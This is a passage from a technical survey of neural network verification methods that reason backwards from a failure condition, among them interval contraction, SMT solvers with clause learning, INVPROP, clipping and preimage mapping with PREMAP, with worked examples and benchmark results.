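Thrun first applied this method to neural networks in 1994, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, and called it validity interval analysis. He wanted to make networks understandable by extracting rules of the form "if the input lies in this box, then the class is C". To test a rule, he negated its condition on the output, as one does to obtain a failure set, and narrowed the intervals of all the neurons. If the intervals became inconsistent, the rule was true of the network.

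Unlike the one-term rule, Thrun's method considers the conditions on all of a layer's neurons together. It finds the smallest and largest value each variable can take using linear programming, a standard technique for maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear inequalities. In the worked example with y ≥ 2.4, the conditions on the inputs were x1 + x2 ≥ 1.4 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0.4. Adding them gives 2·x1 ≥ 1.8, so linear programming raises the lower limit of x1 to 0.9, compared with 0.8 under the one-term rule.

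This extra strength does not help with the case of y ≥ 1.8. The inputs (0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0) both satisfy every condition that the backward pass placed on z1 and z2, so linear programming can't raise the lower limit of either input. The method lost the necessary information one layer later, where it treated a1 and a2 as independent. Thrun recognised this limitation, writing that the refinement is overly careful and can miss correct rules because linear programming analyses each layer separately. He also noted the computation needed to run many linear programs.

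Thrun tested the method on a network trained on 8,192 examples to predict the position of a five-jointed robot arm's tip from its joint angles. Some joint positions would drive the arm into the table it stood on, and he wanted rules that separate these from the safe ones. He started each rule from a single random position, then widened its intervals a little at a time as long as the analysis could prove the rule. One rule began with an upper and a lower limit for each joint, and widening removed eight of these ten limits. The resulting rule is that the arm is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°, which covers 17.1% of all joint positions by volume.

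Most rules were much narrower than this. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space of joint positions, the first 100 covered 47.8%, and the first 1,000 covered 61.6%. After 10,000 rules, 15.6% of the space still had no proof either way. The regions that are easy to prove lie far from the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, and the rules become smaller as they approach it. No finite number of boxes can fill the space exactly when that boundary is curved. The rules describe the network, so their accuracy for the arm depends on how well the network models its geometry.

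### The XOR experiment

A much smaller network shows what the backward passes add. Forets and Schilling repeated an experiment from a technical report that Thrun published in the same year. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden sigmoid neurons and one sigmoid output. It was trained on an approximate version of XOR ("exclusive or"), in which the output should be near 1 when exactly one input is near 1.

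The experiments cover five scenarios with different restrictions on the inputs and output. In the third, the first input is high and the output must be at least 0.5, so the second input should be low. Forward propagation alone leaves the output in [0.5, 0.94] and cannot restrict the second input. Adding backward passes shrinks the output range to [0.5, 0.86] and limits the second input to at most 0.41.

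Forets and Schilling give the range of x1 in this scenario as [0, 2], which extends beyond the input domain, and omit the decimal point from the output limit of 0.86. The weights in their paper reproduce all three results, rounded up, if x1 lies in [0.8, 1]. With that range, the weights produce the following sequence.

| Backward passes so far | Upper limit on x2 | Upper limit on the output |
|---|---|---|
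| 0 | 1 | 0.931 |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.867 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.408 | 0.850 |
| Limit of the procedure | 0.404 | 0.850 |
| True value | 0.382 | 0.822 |

In the first backward pass, an output of at least 0.5 requires the output neuron's input to be at least 0. The first hidden neuron contributes to that input with a negative weight, so its value cannot exceed 0.704. Inverting its sigmoid limits its own input to at most 0.866, and the affine rule then gives x2 ≤ 0.575. This limit on x2 reduces the largest possible value of the second hidden neuron, which tightens the limit on the first in the next round. Most of the improvement comes in the first two rounds. A small gap remains after any number of rounds because the intervals treat the two hidden neurons as independent.

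The other scenarios are less informative about the backward passes. In the first, a low first input and a high second input lead to an output between 0.51 and 0.79, and Forets and Schilling note that forward propagation gives the same result. The fifth restricts both inputs to low values and requires an output of at least 0.5. The ranges become empty after one iteration, which proves that the failure cannot happen. But if both inputs are at most 0.2, a single forward pass already limits the output to 0.38, so the proof did not need the backward direction.

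### Continuous constraint programming

In constraint programming, a user states a problem as a list of variables, a range for each and the constraints that connect them. A general-purpose solver then alternates between shrinking the ranges and searching. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) proposes treating neural networks as such problems, with real-valued variables. Each affine layer becomes a set of equations, each ReLU becomes an equation containing a maximum, and the failure set becomes one more constraint. Because the solver works on all constraints in both directions, it can use the failure set without a special method.

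Their solver, JET, breaks the equations into pieces with three variables each. For a piece such as x = y + z, it intersects the range of x with that of y + z, the range of y with that of x − z, and the range of z with that of x − y. Tsao and Talbot call each such step a propagator and require it to meet the two conditions for a contractor and to be monotone, meaning that a smaller starting box never leads to a larger result. JET also rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so rounding errors do not remove a solution.

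When the ranges stop shrinking, JET runs the network on the midpoint of the input box. If the network fails there, the midpoint is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise JET halves the widest input range and continues with each half, a procedure known as branch and prune. It splits only the inputs, because they determine the values of all the neurons. Once a box is narrower than a millionth, JET sets it aside as unknown. If every box becomes empty, the network is safe, but if unknown boxes remain and JET has found no counterexample, it returns "unknown".

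In the worked example with a threshold of 1.8, this search makes up for the weak contraction. The midpoint of the full square gives y = 1, and the midpoint of the surviving right half, (0.75, 0.5), gives y = 1.5. Once the search narrows x1 to [0.875, 1], the midpoint has x1 = 0.9375, so y is at least 1.875 for any x2, which is above the threshold.

The published results are weak so far. Tsao and Talbot chose nine instances from a benchmark of networks with one hidden layer, gave each solver five minutes per instance, and turned off the attacks that some verifiers use to find counterexamples quickly. JET solved two instances, both small and with counterexamples, and ran out of time on the other seven. The verifier Marabou found counterexamples for six instances, including those two, and NeuralSAT solved eight of the nine.

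Tsao and Talbot describe JET as competitive with existing tools, but these counts give little support for that. They also stress that JET gave no wrong answers, whereas α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each reported a network as safe when it had a counterexample. However, JET gave only two answers, which is too few to establish its reliability. It did not prove any property in this test. The experiment also did not include a forward-only version of the solver, so it does not show how much backward propagation helped.

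Tsao and Talbot suggest two causes for the timeouts. First, breaking the network into three-variable pieces makes the problem much larger, because a single neuron with 100 inputs becomes about 200 small constraints, each with its own intermediate variable. Second, intervals may be too imprecise because they don't represent how neurons depend on one another. Tsao and Talbot plan to replace intervals with representations that include these dependencies.

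## Using the failure constraint inside modern verifiers

Interval contraction is weak because it ignores how neurons depend on one another. Other verifiers represent these dependencies with linear equations or linear bounds, and still use the failure set from the start. Some are complete solvers, which split the problem into cases until they have settled every case. Others are forward verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, with a backward step added.

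### Refuting the failure case by case

Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) and its successor Marabou assume that the failure has happened and look for a contradiction. Both are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine reasoning about yes-or-no choices (here, whether each neuron is on) with reasoning about numbers (whether any values fit those choices).

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, describe how Marabou sets up the problem. Each neuron has one variable for its input and one for its output. The layers become linear equations, the input domain and the failure set become limits on the variables, and the ReLUs remain as separate constraints. The solver then repeats three steps:

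1. It tightens the limits forwards and backwards, as interval contraction does. Some of the new limits settle whether a ReLU is on or off.
2. It checks whether any values satisfy all the equations and limits together, leaving aside the ReLUs that are still unsettled. If none do, the case is closed.
3. Otherwise, it picks an unsettled ReLU and splits the case in two, one with the neuron on and one with it off.

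Reluplex's main idea was to delay the splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, with steps that repair violated ReLU constraints. It splits only on neurons that need repeated repair.

In the worked example with y ≥ 2.4, only the second neuron needs a split, and y is at most 2 in both cases. By Farkas' lemma, whenever linear constraints have no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an impossible statement, here 2 ≥ 2.4. The weights therefore prove that the constraints have no solution, and a separate program can check this proof with simple arithmetic.

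### Learning from a contradiction

In a larger network, a contradiction may appear only after many splits, most of them unrelated to it. PICID, which extends Marabou, traces the limits used in the weighted sum back to the splits that produced them. Suppose the solver has fixed the states of ten neurons, but the contradiction depends only on neuron 3 being on and neuron 7 being off. PICID records this pair of states as impossible in a *conflict clause*. It can then skip every other branch that contains the pair, and it can set neuron 7 to on whenever neuron 3 is on.

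Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format, on four benchmarks from the annual competition. On the properties that every configuration proved, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast. On the aircraft benchmark ACAS Xu, with 90 minutes per query, PICID proved 95 properties and Marabou proved 82. PICID also changes how the solver chooses the next neuron to split, so clause learning may not account for the whole gain. NeuralSAT, which also learns clauses, proved 135. Isac and colleagues attribute the gap to PICID's lack of symbolic bounds, which are harder to turn into detailed proofs. In their preliminary tests, the general-purpose SMT solver CVC5 solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours.

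### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore easy to check by running the network, but finding one is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true and false values that meet a list of conditions.

To show the second part, we build a network from such a list. Let 1 mean true and 0 mean false. The condition "p or not q" fails only when p = 0 and q = 1, so ReLU(q − p) is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. Every other condition has a similar term. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so for each input x we add x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

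The network needs only one hidden layer, and its output is the sum of all these terms. The output is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the inputs are zeros and ones that meet every condition. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can be 0 or less would therefore solve every Boolean satisfiability problem quickly, which no known algorithm does.

Working backwards does not avoid this difficulty, because the problem is the same. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the competition results show that verifiers can solve many practical instances.

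### The same question as an integer program

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u] and output a, we add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, these force a = z, so the neuron is on, and if δ = 0, they force a = 0. Together with the layer equations, the input domain and the failure set, they describe the failing inputs exactly. A solver can then look for one failing input, or find the smallest x1 among all of them. For y ≥ 1.8 in the worked example, the smallest x1 is 0.8.

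If we let δ take any value between 0 and 1, the four constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation used in forward bounding. The problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve but allows neuron values that no input produces. Integer solvers start from this relaxation and use branch and bound on δ to remove these false solutions. Zelazny and colleagues note that this approach works for small networks but scales poorly to larger ones.

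### How INVPROP carries the constraint backwards

INVPROP, Kotha and colleagues' algorithm, starts from the integer program but computes an approximate answer to save time. For a chosen direction c, it computes a lower bound on c·x over all failing inputs. Setting c = (1, 0) gives a lower limit on x1, and c = (−1, 0) gives an upper limit. Other directions can give slanted boundaries. The whole preimage lies on one side of each boundary, so the boundaries together enclose an outer approximation of it.

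The first simplification replaces each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation. In the worked example this gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, as in forward bounding. If y is at least 2.4, then 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 must be at least 1.9. Since x2 is at most 1, x1 is at least 0.933, and since x1 is at most 1, x2 is at least 0.8.

A linear programming solver could find these limits, but it would have to run twice for every neuron, which is too slow for a large network. INVPROP instead uses the dual of the linear program, which turns the output constraint into part of the quantity to minimise. With the failure set written as Hf(x) + d ≤ 0, it takes a vector of multipliers γ, none of them negative, and minimises

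c·x + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d)

over the whole input domain. For a failing input, the bracket is zero or negative, so the second term can only lower the total. The minimum is therefore no higher than c·x for any failing input, which makes it a valid lower bound whatever γ is.

To bound x1 in the worked example, we minimise x1 + γ(2.4 − y). Replacing y with its linear upper bound gives x1 + γ(1.9 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2), whose minimum over the square depends on γ:

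| γ | Lower bound on x1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 |
| 2/3 | 0.933 |
| 1 | 0.9 |

With γ = 0, the failure constraint has no effect, and the limit is the one the input domain already gave. The best choice, γ = 2/3, gives the same limit as the linear program.

Because f(x) now appears in the quantity to minimise, ordinary back-substitution can handle it. The calculation starts at the output with the multipliers γ and passes them back through each layer's weights. At each ReLU, it keeps the coefficient if the neuron is on, sets it to zero if the neuron is off, and multiplies it by the slope of the upper or lower line if the neuron is unstable. The result is a linear expression in the inputs, which is easy to minimise over a box.

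The same calculation can bound a hidden neuron instead of c·x, so the output constraint also tightens the bounds on intermediate layers. INVPROP processes all the neurons of a layer in parallel on a GPU and improves γ and the lower-line slopes α by gradient ascent. If the ascent stops early, the bounds are looser but still valid.

### Why every layer needs several rounds

In forward bounding, a neuron's limits depend only on the layers before it, but including the output constraint makes them depend on the layers after it as well. Tighter limits on a late neuron bring its straight lines closer to the ReLU, which lets the output constraint tighten the limits on earlier neurons. Those limits then tighten the late neuron's limits again. INVPROP therefore sweeps from the last hidden layer back to the inputs, and repeats this until the bounds stop improving.

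The second round completes the proof in the worked example. With x1 in [0.933, 1] and x2 in [0.8, 1], the second neuron's input lies in [−0.067, 0.2] instead of [−1, 1]. Its new upper line is 0.75·z2 + 0.05, which gives y ≤ 1.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.05. So y is at most 2.05 on the remaining box, which contradicts y ≥ 2.4. The proof needed no splits, even though the same relaxation on the full square was too loose, giving only y ≤ 2.5.

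For y ≥ 1.8, where interval contraction removed nothing from the full square, the first round gives x1 ≥ 0.533. Further rounds raise this bound to 0.692, 0.753 and 0.779, and it converges to 0.8. The bounds on x2 stay at 0 and 1, so the box converges to the smallest one that contains all the failing inputs, though nearly half of that box consists of inputs that don't fail.

The effect is much larger in deep networks. In one of Kotha and colleagues' control experiments, on a 21-layer network, repeated rounds reduced the total width of one hidden layer's intervals by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the final region by four orders of magnitude. However, the time needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, so Kotha and colleagues suggest applying the output constraint only to the layers nearest the output in large networks.

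### Tests on controllers and on misplaced confidence

Kotha and colleagues first tested INVPROP on the double integrator, the object pushed along a line, and looked for the states that lead into the forbidden region ten steps later. They compared it with ReBreach-LP, which Rober and colleagues published in 2022, and estimated the volumes of each computed region and the true preimage from a million random samples. ReBreach-LP's region had about 4,021 times the volume of the true preimage, even though the method split the input domain. INVPROP's region had 1.46 times the true volume without any splitting, and took 18 seconds to compute, compared with 43 for ReBreach-LP. Kotha and colleagues left out a newer method because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps.

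The second test used a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose state has three position and three velocity components. The aim was to enclose the positions from which it could hit an obstacle.

| Method | Volume of the region | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| ReBreach-LP | 64 | 11.8 |
| ReBreach-LP, failure set cut into 15,625 pieces | 0.064 | 662.2 |
| INVPROP | 0.0000249 | 213.8 |

Kotha and colleagues write that INVPROP's region is 257 times tighter than the best alternative's and that INVPROP runs 3.29 times faster. The figures in their table imply factors of about 2,570 and 3.1, so either the text or the table contains an error. The improvement in tightness is large either way.

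In the third test, Kotha and colleagues used the classifier with an abstention score and looked for all the inputs that it assigns to a known class with high confidence. Each input consists of two numbers, and they enclosed the region with 40 straight lines at evenly spaced angles. INVPROP took 3.8 seconds and produced a region 4.39 times the size of the true one. Solving the integer program for each line reduced this ratio to 1.47 but took 26 minutes.

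The integer program places each line exactly, so most of its remaining excess comes from the shape of the true region. That region is not convex, and straight lines that each keep all of it on one side cannot follow a dent in its boundary. Splitting the input domain into four parts and running INVPROP on each reduced the ratio to 1.14 in 12 seconds, which is lower than the exact solver achieved without splitting. Kotha and colleagues call this a simple proof of concept. The problem has only two inputs, so the result doesn't show whether the approach would work on images, where 40 boundaries would not even give each input an upper and a lower limit.

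### Searching only the misclassified inputs

Robustness verification can use the same idea. Let f(x) be the correct label's score minus a wrong label's score, so a counterexample is an input with f(x) ≤ 0. A forward verifier looks for the minimum of f over the whole input domain. INVPROP looks for the minimum over only those inputs where f(x) ≤ 0. If there are none, the network is robust against that label. If there are some, the minimum is the same as before, so the extra condition loses nothing. It helps because the verifier can use it to narrow the hidden neurons. (One sentence in the paper prints the condition as f(x) ≥ 0, but the formula before it has the correct sign.)

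Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested it on four digit classifiers, using 50 images for each and allowing five minutes per image. The combined tool verified 154 of the 200 cases, compared with 149 for α,β-CROWN alone. DeepSRGR, an earlier method that also uses the output constraint but relies on a linear programming solver, verified 133. DeepSRGR did best on one network, with 31 images against 30, but its average times ranged from 13 minutes to two and a half hours, while the combined tool averaged between 1 and 9 seconds.

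Kotha and colleagues also tested an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs. α,β-CROWN could prove 348 of the 464 instances without tightening any hidden layer, so they compared it with and without INVPROP on the remaining 116. α,β-CROWN alone verified 48 of these. With INVPROP applied to the last two hidden layers, it verified six more and was faster on almost all of them. This shows the method can run on a large network, although it proved few additional instances. The benchmark also suits INVPROP because the failure set is a list of inequalities that must all hold. A failure set that joins many wrong labels with "or" gives the hidden layers a weaker constraint, unless the verifier checks each label separately.

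### Clipping the input domain

INVPROP recomputes bounds to account for the failure constraint. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) instead reuses bounds that the verifier has already computed. A linear bound that is too loose to prove a whole box safe may still prove part of it safe. The verifier can discard that part and continue with the rest.

In the worked example, the forward bound y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 proves that no input with 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 < 1.9 can reach an output of 2.4. The smallest box around the remaining inputs has x1 ≥ 0.933 and x2 ≥ 0.8, the same limits as INVPROP's first round. These limits can be found directly by isolating one input at a time, the same rule that interval contraction applies to a single neuron. The rule is more effective here because it is applied to a bound for the whole network, in which part of x2's contribution has already cancelled.

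Zhou and colleagues call this *relaxed clipping*. It needs only a few operations per input, and the verifier then re-evaluates its stored expressions for the hidden neurons on the smaller box. On a network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds to recompute all the bounds. Splits on ReLUs also supply constraints for clipping. For example, if a branch assumes a neuron is on, the neuron's linear upper bound must be at least zero there.

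Their stronger version, *complete clipping*, bounds each selected hidden neuron directly under the linear constraints, without an intermediate box, using multipliers as INVPROP does. With one constraint, the best multiplier is one of a short list of values that the program can sort and check. With several, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds, whereas a commercial linear programming solver took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations.

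The table shows the number of subproblems and the total time on three competition benchmarks where the verifier splits the input domain. The relaxed clipping column shows results for the better variant of that method, which splits each box before clipping it.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of controllers) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
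| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys (components of computer systems) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping left the fewest subproblems on all three benchmarks, but on nn4sys it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping because it did more work on each subproblem. The times without clipping may come from the competition's hardware, so subproblem counts are a safer way to compare results with and without clipping. Clipping added one proof on ACAS Xu and none on the other two benchmarks.

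Clipping made more difference on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove the stability of a quadrotor controller over a large range of states, with a limit of three days. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN ran out of time. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. Over an even larger range, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. On image classifiers, where the verifier splits on ReLUs, the gains were moderate. With clipping, one configuration verified 126 instances instead of 119 on CIFAR-100, and 140 instead of 135 on TinyImageNet.

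Clip-and-Verify is now part of α,β-CROWN, as INVPROP is, so the leading forward verifier already contains two forms of backward deduction.

### Reusing contradictions on related questions

Verification often involves many similar queries about one network. To find how far an image can change before its label does, for instance, an analyst can do a binary search, running the verifier with a different limit on the change at each step. Most verifiers start from scratch each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) reuses the conflict clauses from earlier runs of Marabou in later ones.

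Reusing learned clauses is sound only if the new question is stricter, meaning that its input domain and failure set lie within the old ones. In the worked example with y ≥ 2.4, the verifier learns that the second neuron cannot be on. This clause remains valid if we shrink the square or raise the threshold. But if we let the inputs go up to 1.3, the input (1.3, 0) turns the neuron on and gives an output of 2.6, so a verifier using the old clause would miss a real failure. In the search for the largest safe change to an image, a run can therefore reuse clauses only from runs that allowed larger changes.

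Elsaleh and colleagues tested this search on 1,000 images of digits. Reusing clauses cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185.

The gain was larger when the verifier ran out of time and split the input domain, because each half lies within the original domain and can inherit every clause from the unfinished run. On 491 queries from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. The inherited clauses closed a branch or fixed a neuron's state only 1.7 times per query on average. A few such deductions can save a lot of time because an early one removes everything below it in the search.

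In the third test, the verifier searched for the smallest set of pixels that guarantees a traffic sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced any clauses that a later query could reuse. For those 70, the average set the verifier found within its time limit shrank from 849 pixels to 844.

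## Mapping the region of failing inputs

To exclude the inputs that a network handles badly, an engineer needs to know which inputs fail and which don't. A complete verifier can stop at its first counterexample, and the boundaries that INVPROP computes enclose harmless inputs along with the failing ones. Exact methods can separate the two only for small ReLU networks, so larger networks need an inner and an outer approximation of the failing region.

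### The exact region

A linear inequality divides the input space in two, and the side where it holds is a *half-space*. The set where several linear inequalities all hold is a *polyhedron*, or a *polytope* if bounded. A failure set written as a list of linear inequalities is therefore a polyhedron, and the exact method pulls it back through the network one layer at a time.

Linear inequalities stay linear when we carry them back through an affine layer. A ReLU layer takes more work because we have to treat every on-off pattern of its neurons separately. Within one pattern, each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so the inequalities are again linear in the layer's inputs. Adding the conditions that define the pattern, such as z1 ≥ 0, gives one polyhedron per pattern, which may be empty. We carry the non-empty polyhedra back through the preceding affine layer and repeat these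 steps until we reach the network's inputs, where the union of all the polyhedra is the preimage.

For y ≥ 1.8 in the worked example, the failure set is a1 + a2 ≥ 1.8, and the two neurons have four patterns.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Condition for failure | Conditions on the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | z1 + z2 ≥ 1.8 | x1 ≥ 0.9 and x1 ≥ x2 |
| on | off | z1 ≥ 1.8 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.8 and x1 ≤ x2 |
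| off | on | z2 ≥ 1.8 | x1 − x2 ≥ 1.8 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 |
| off | off | 0 ≥ 1.8 | impossible |

The pattern with only the second neuron on gives a region that contains the point (1, −1) but lies entirely outside the square. The two remaining pieces have areas of 0.095 and 0.01, for a total of 0.105. Together they contain exactly the inputs in the square with x1 ≥ 0.9 or x1 + x2 ≥ 1.8, which form a strip along the right edge and a small triangle beside the top of the strip.

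This region is not convex. The inputs (0.9, 0) and (0.8, 1) both fail, but the point halfway between them gives an output of only 1.7. The smallest convex region around all the failing inputs has an area of 0.15, so any method that returns a single polytope overstates the failing area by at least 43%. A union of polytopes can avoid this error.

Maire published an algorithm of this kind in 1999 to extract rules from networks. It handled sigmoid activations by approximating them with piecewise-linear functions. Forets and Schilling suspect that the work remained little known because hardly anyone then used activations that were themselves piecewise linear. The algorithm's assumptions also ruled out the ReLU, so Forets and Schilling extended it to treat constant pieces (the off state) separately from the others. Matoba and Fleuret computed exact preimages in 2020 for networks that advise aircraft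 on avoiding collisions.

### How the cost grows

A layer of n ReLUs has 2ⁿ patterns, so each polyhedron can turn into 2ⁿ new ones at every layer. For k layers of n neurons, Forets and Schilling give a worst-case number of polyhedra proportional to bᵏⁿ, where b is the number of straight pieces in the activation function. A ReLU has two pieces, so each added neuron doubles the bound.

The number of polytopes is often much smaller than this bound. Zhang and colleagues ran Matoba and Fleuret's algorithm on the parking network, which has two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons. These 20 neurons have about a million possible activation patterns, but the exact region for each parking lot consisted of 7 to 20 polytopes. Forets and Schilling likewise found that most polyhedra were empty in networks with wide layers.

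Geometry partly explains this. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. Ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 regions, so 10 neurons can produce at most 56 of the 1,024 combinations of on and off. With 10 or more inputs, however, all 1,024 combinations can occur, so image classifiers don't benefit from this limit.

The algorithm still needed about 53 minutes per parking lot to find the few non-empty pieces. On nine networks from an aircraft collision avoidance system, it took an average of 106 minutes and returned 131 polytopes. It could not handle the controllers in Zhang and colleagues' other experiments, even the smallest, which had two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

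One shortcut is to follow only one polyhedron backwards at each layer, returning to try another if it leads to an empty set. Any region found this way is an inner approximation of the preimage, so it contains only failing inputs but may leave out most of them.

### A parabola outside its training range

An exact preimage can reveal how a network behaves on inputs that nobody thought to test. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute x²/20, using 100 samples with x between −20 and 20. The training outputs therefore lay between 0 and 20. They then computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, far above that range.

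The preimage consists of two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. For the true parabola, the intervals would be from −45.83 to −44.72 and from 44.72 to 45.83. So the network has the right general shape, with one branch on each side of zero, but its branches are in the wrong places and are not symmetric.

This follows from the published weights. Once x is above about 13, no neuron changes state again, and the network's output is a straight line with a slope of about 1.65. Below about −11 it is another straight line, with a slope of about −1.4. The parabola has a slope of 4.5 near x = 45, so the network's output reaches 100 much further from zero than the parabola does.

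A forward method could also find these inputs, but someone would first have to choose a range of x to search, and the training data gives no reason to try 70 or −79. The exact backward method doesn't need such a range. The network in this experiment has only one input and six hidden neurons, so the experiment doesn't test whether this advantage holds for networks of practical size.

### One region inside and one around

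We can describe the region with less computation by using the linear bounds from forward bounding, if we treat each bound's whole expression as a boundary, as clipping does, rather than using only its highest value.

In the worked example, y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5. An input can fail only if the right-hand side is at least 1.8, so all failing inputs satisfy 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 1.3. The region that satisfies this inequality is an outer approximation with an area of 0.30, nearly three times the area of the true failing region.

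The lower bound was y ≥ (1 + α)x1 + (1 − α)x2, for any α between 0 and 1. The network certainly fails wherever the right-hand side reaches 1.8. With α = 1, the bound becomes y ≥ 2·x1, and the inner approximation is the strip x1 ≥ 0.9, with an area of 0.10. With α = 0, the inner approximation is the corner triangle x1 + x2 ≥ 1.8, with an area of 0.02.

Every α gave the same minimum of 0 for y, so the choice of α makes no difference to a verifier that computes only the minimum. But it changes the area by a factor of five, so a method that maps regions cannot simply reuse the settings chosen for a forward verifier.

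Without any splits, we now know that between 10% and 30% of the square fails. Splitting narrows this range.

| Split | Inner area | Outer area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Input domain cut at x1 = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Second neuron on or off | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Cutting the square rules out its left half and tightens the upper line on the right, but doesn't change the inner area. Splitting on the second neuron removes the relaxation, so the upper and lower bounds coincide in each case and we recover the two exact pieces.

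As with contraction, we could also work from the harmless outputs, y < 1.8. The complement of an inner approximation of the harmless region is an outer approximation of the failing region. Many experiments in this literature map the inputs that produce a desired output, such as a correct label, so we need to take the complement of their regions to approximate the failing one.

### How PREMAP chooses where to refine

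Zhang and colleagues' PREMAP turns these steps into an algorithm for larger networks. Their first version, from 2024, computed inner approximations only, and the extended version computes either kind. For a failure set with several inequalities, PREMAP finds a linear bound for each one. Lower bounds give an inner polytope, and upper bounds give an outer one. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose the part of the input domain where the approximation differs most in volume from the true preimage.
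2. Split that part in two, on an input or on the state of a ReLU.
3. Compute new linear bounds in both halves and adjust their parameters to improve the volume.
4. Stop if the total volume is close enough to that of the preimage, or if the budget has run out.

The result is a union of polytopes that don't overlap. A user can stop the algorithm at any point and still have a valid approximation.

PREMAP estimates the volumes by running the network on random inputs. It uses these samples to choose where to work next, but not to prove that a polytope lies inside the preimage or contains it. An unlucky sample can therefore lead to a wasted split or distort the reported coverage, but it cannot put a harmless input into an inner approximation.

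To improve the bounds, PREMAP has to increase the number of samples that fall inside the inner polytope. A count is a poor target for gradient ascent, because it stays constant until a sample crosses the boundary. PREMAP replaces the count with a smooth score:

volume ≈ (V/N) · Σ σ(min of g1(x), …, gK(x))

V is the volume of the current part, the sum runs over N sampled inputs x, and g1 to gK are the linear bounds, which must all be at least 0 inside the polytope. The sigmoid σ counts a sample just outside the polytope nearly as much as one just inside it. The minimum of the bounds is not smooth, so PREMAP replaces it with a smooth function as well.

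PREMAP uses the same score to choose which input to split, trying a cut along every input and keeping the one that scores best. The smooth score matters most at the start, when the inner polytope is often empty and its volume is therefore zero whichever input is cut. On three controllers, using the smooth score instead of volume alone reduced the number of polytopes in the inner approximation by an average of 44% and the time by 51%.

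Trying every input is impractical for an image, so PREMAP splits on ReLUs instead. It chooses the neuron that divides the sampled inputs most evenly between on and off. In later layers, the boundary between on and off is not flat in the input space, so PREMAP replaces it with a linear bound on the neuron to keep the pieces polytopes.

A split also gives information about other neurons. PREMAP uses this information with multipliers like INVPROP's, but applies them to the split instead of the failure constraint. In the half where z ≤ 0, PREMAP adds βz, with β ≥ 0, to the lower bound, passes this term back through the network, and searches for the β that gives the largest volume.

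### PREMAP's results

On the parking network, PREMAP took about one second to find four polytopes that cover 94.5% of the exact region, while the exact algorithm took 53 minutes. PREMAP's outer approximations had 108% of the true volume. On the collision avoidance networks, its inner approximations covered 91% of the region, using 15 polytopes and taking 11 seconds on average. Its outer approximation used a single polytope and had 104% of the true volume.

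Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with an updated version of INVPROP on three controllers, one each for balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and flying an aircraft back into formation. In the table, coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage. The target coverage was at least 0.75 for inner approximations and at most 1.25 for outer ones.

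| Controller and approximation | INVPROP: polytopes, coverage, time | PREMAP: polytopes, coverage, time |
|---|---|---|
| Pole, inner | 81, 0.760, 20 s | 25, 0.766, 13 s |
| Pole, outer | 196, 1.119, 225 s | 8, 1.242, 6 s |
| Spacecraft, inner | 256, 0.756, 325 s | 12, 0.759, 8 s |
| Spacecraft, outer | 221, 1.378, 358 s | 90, 1.247, 50 s |
| Aircraft, inner | 295, 0.441, 361 s | 20, 0.765, 13 s |
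| Aircraft, outer | 205, 1.876, 361 s | 13, 1.232, 9 s |

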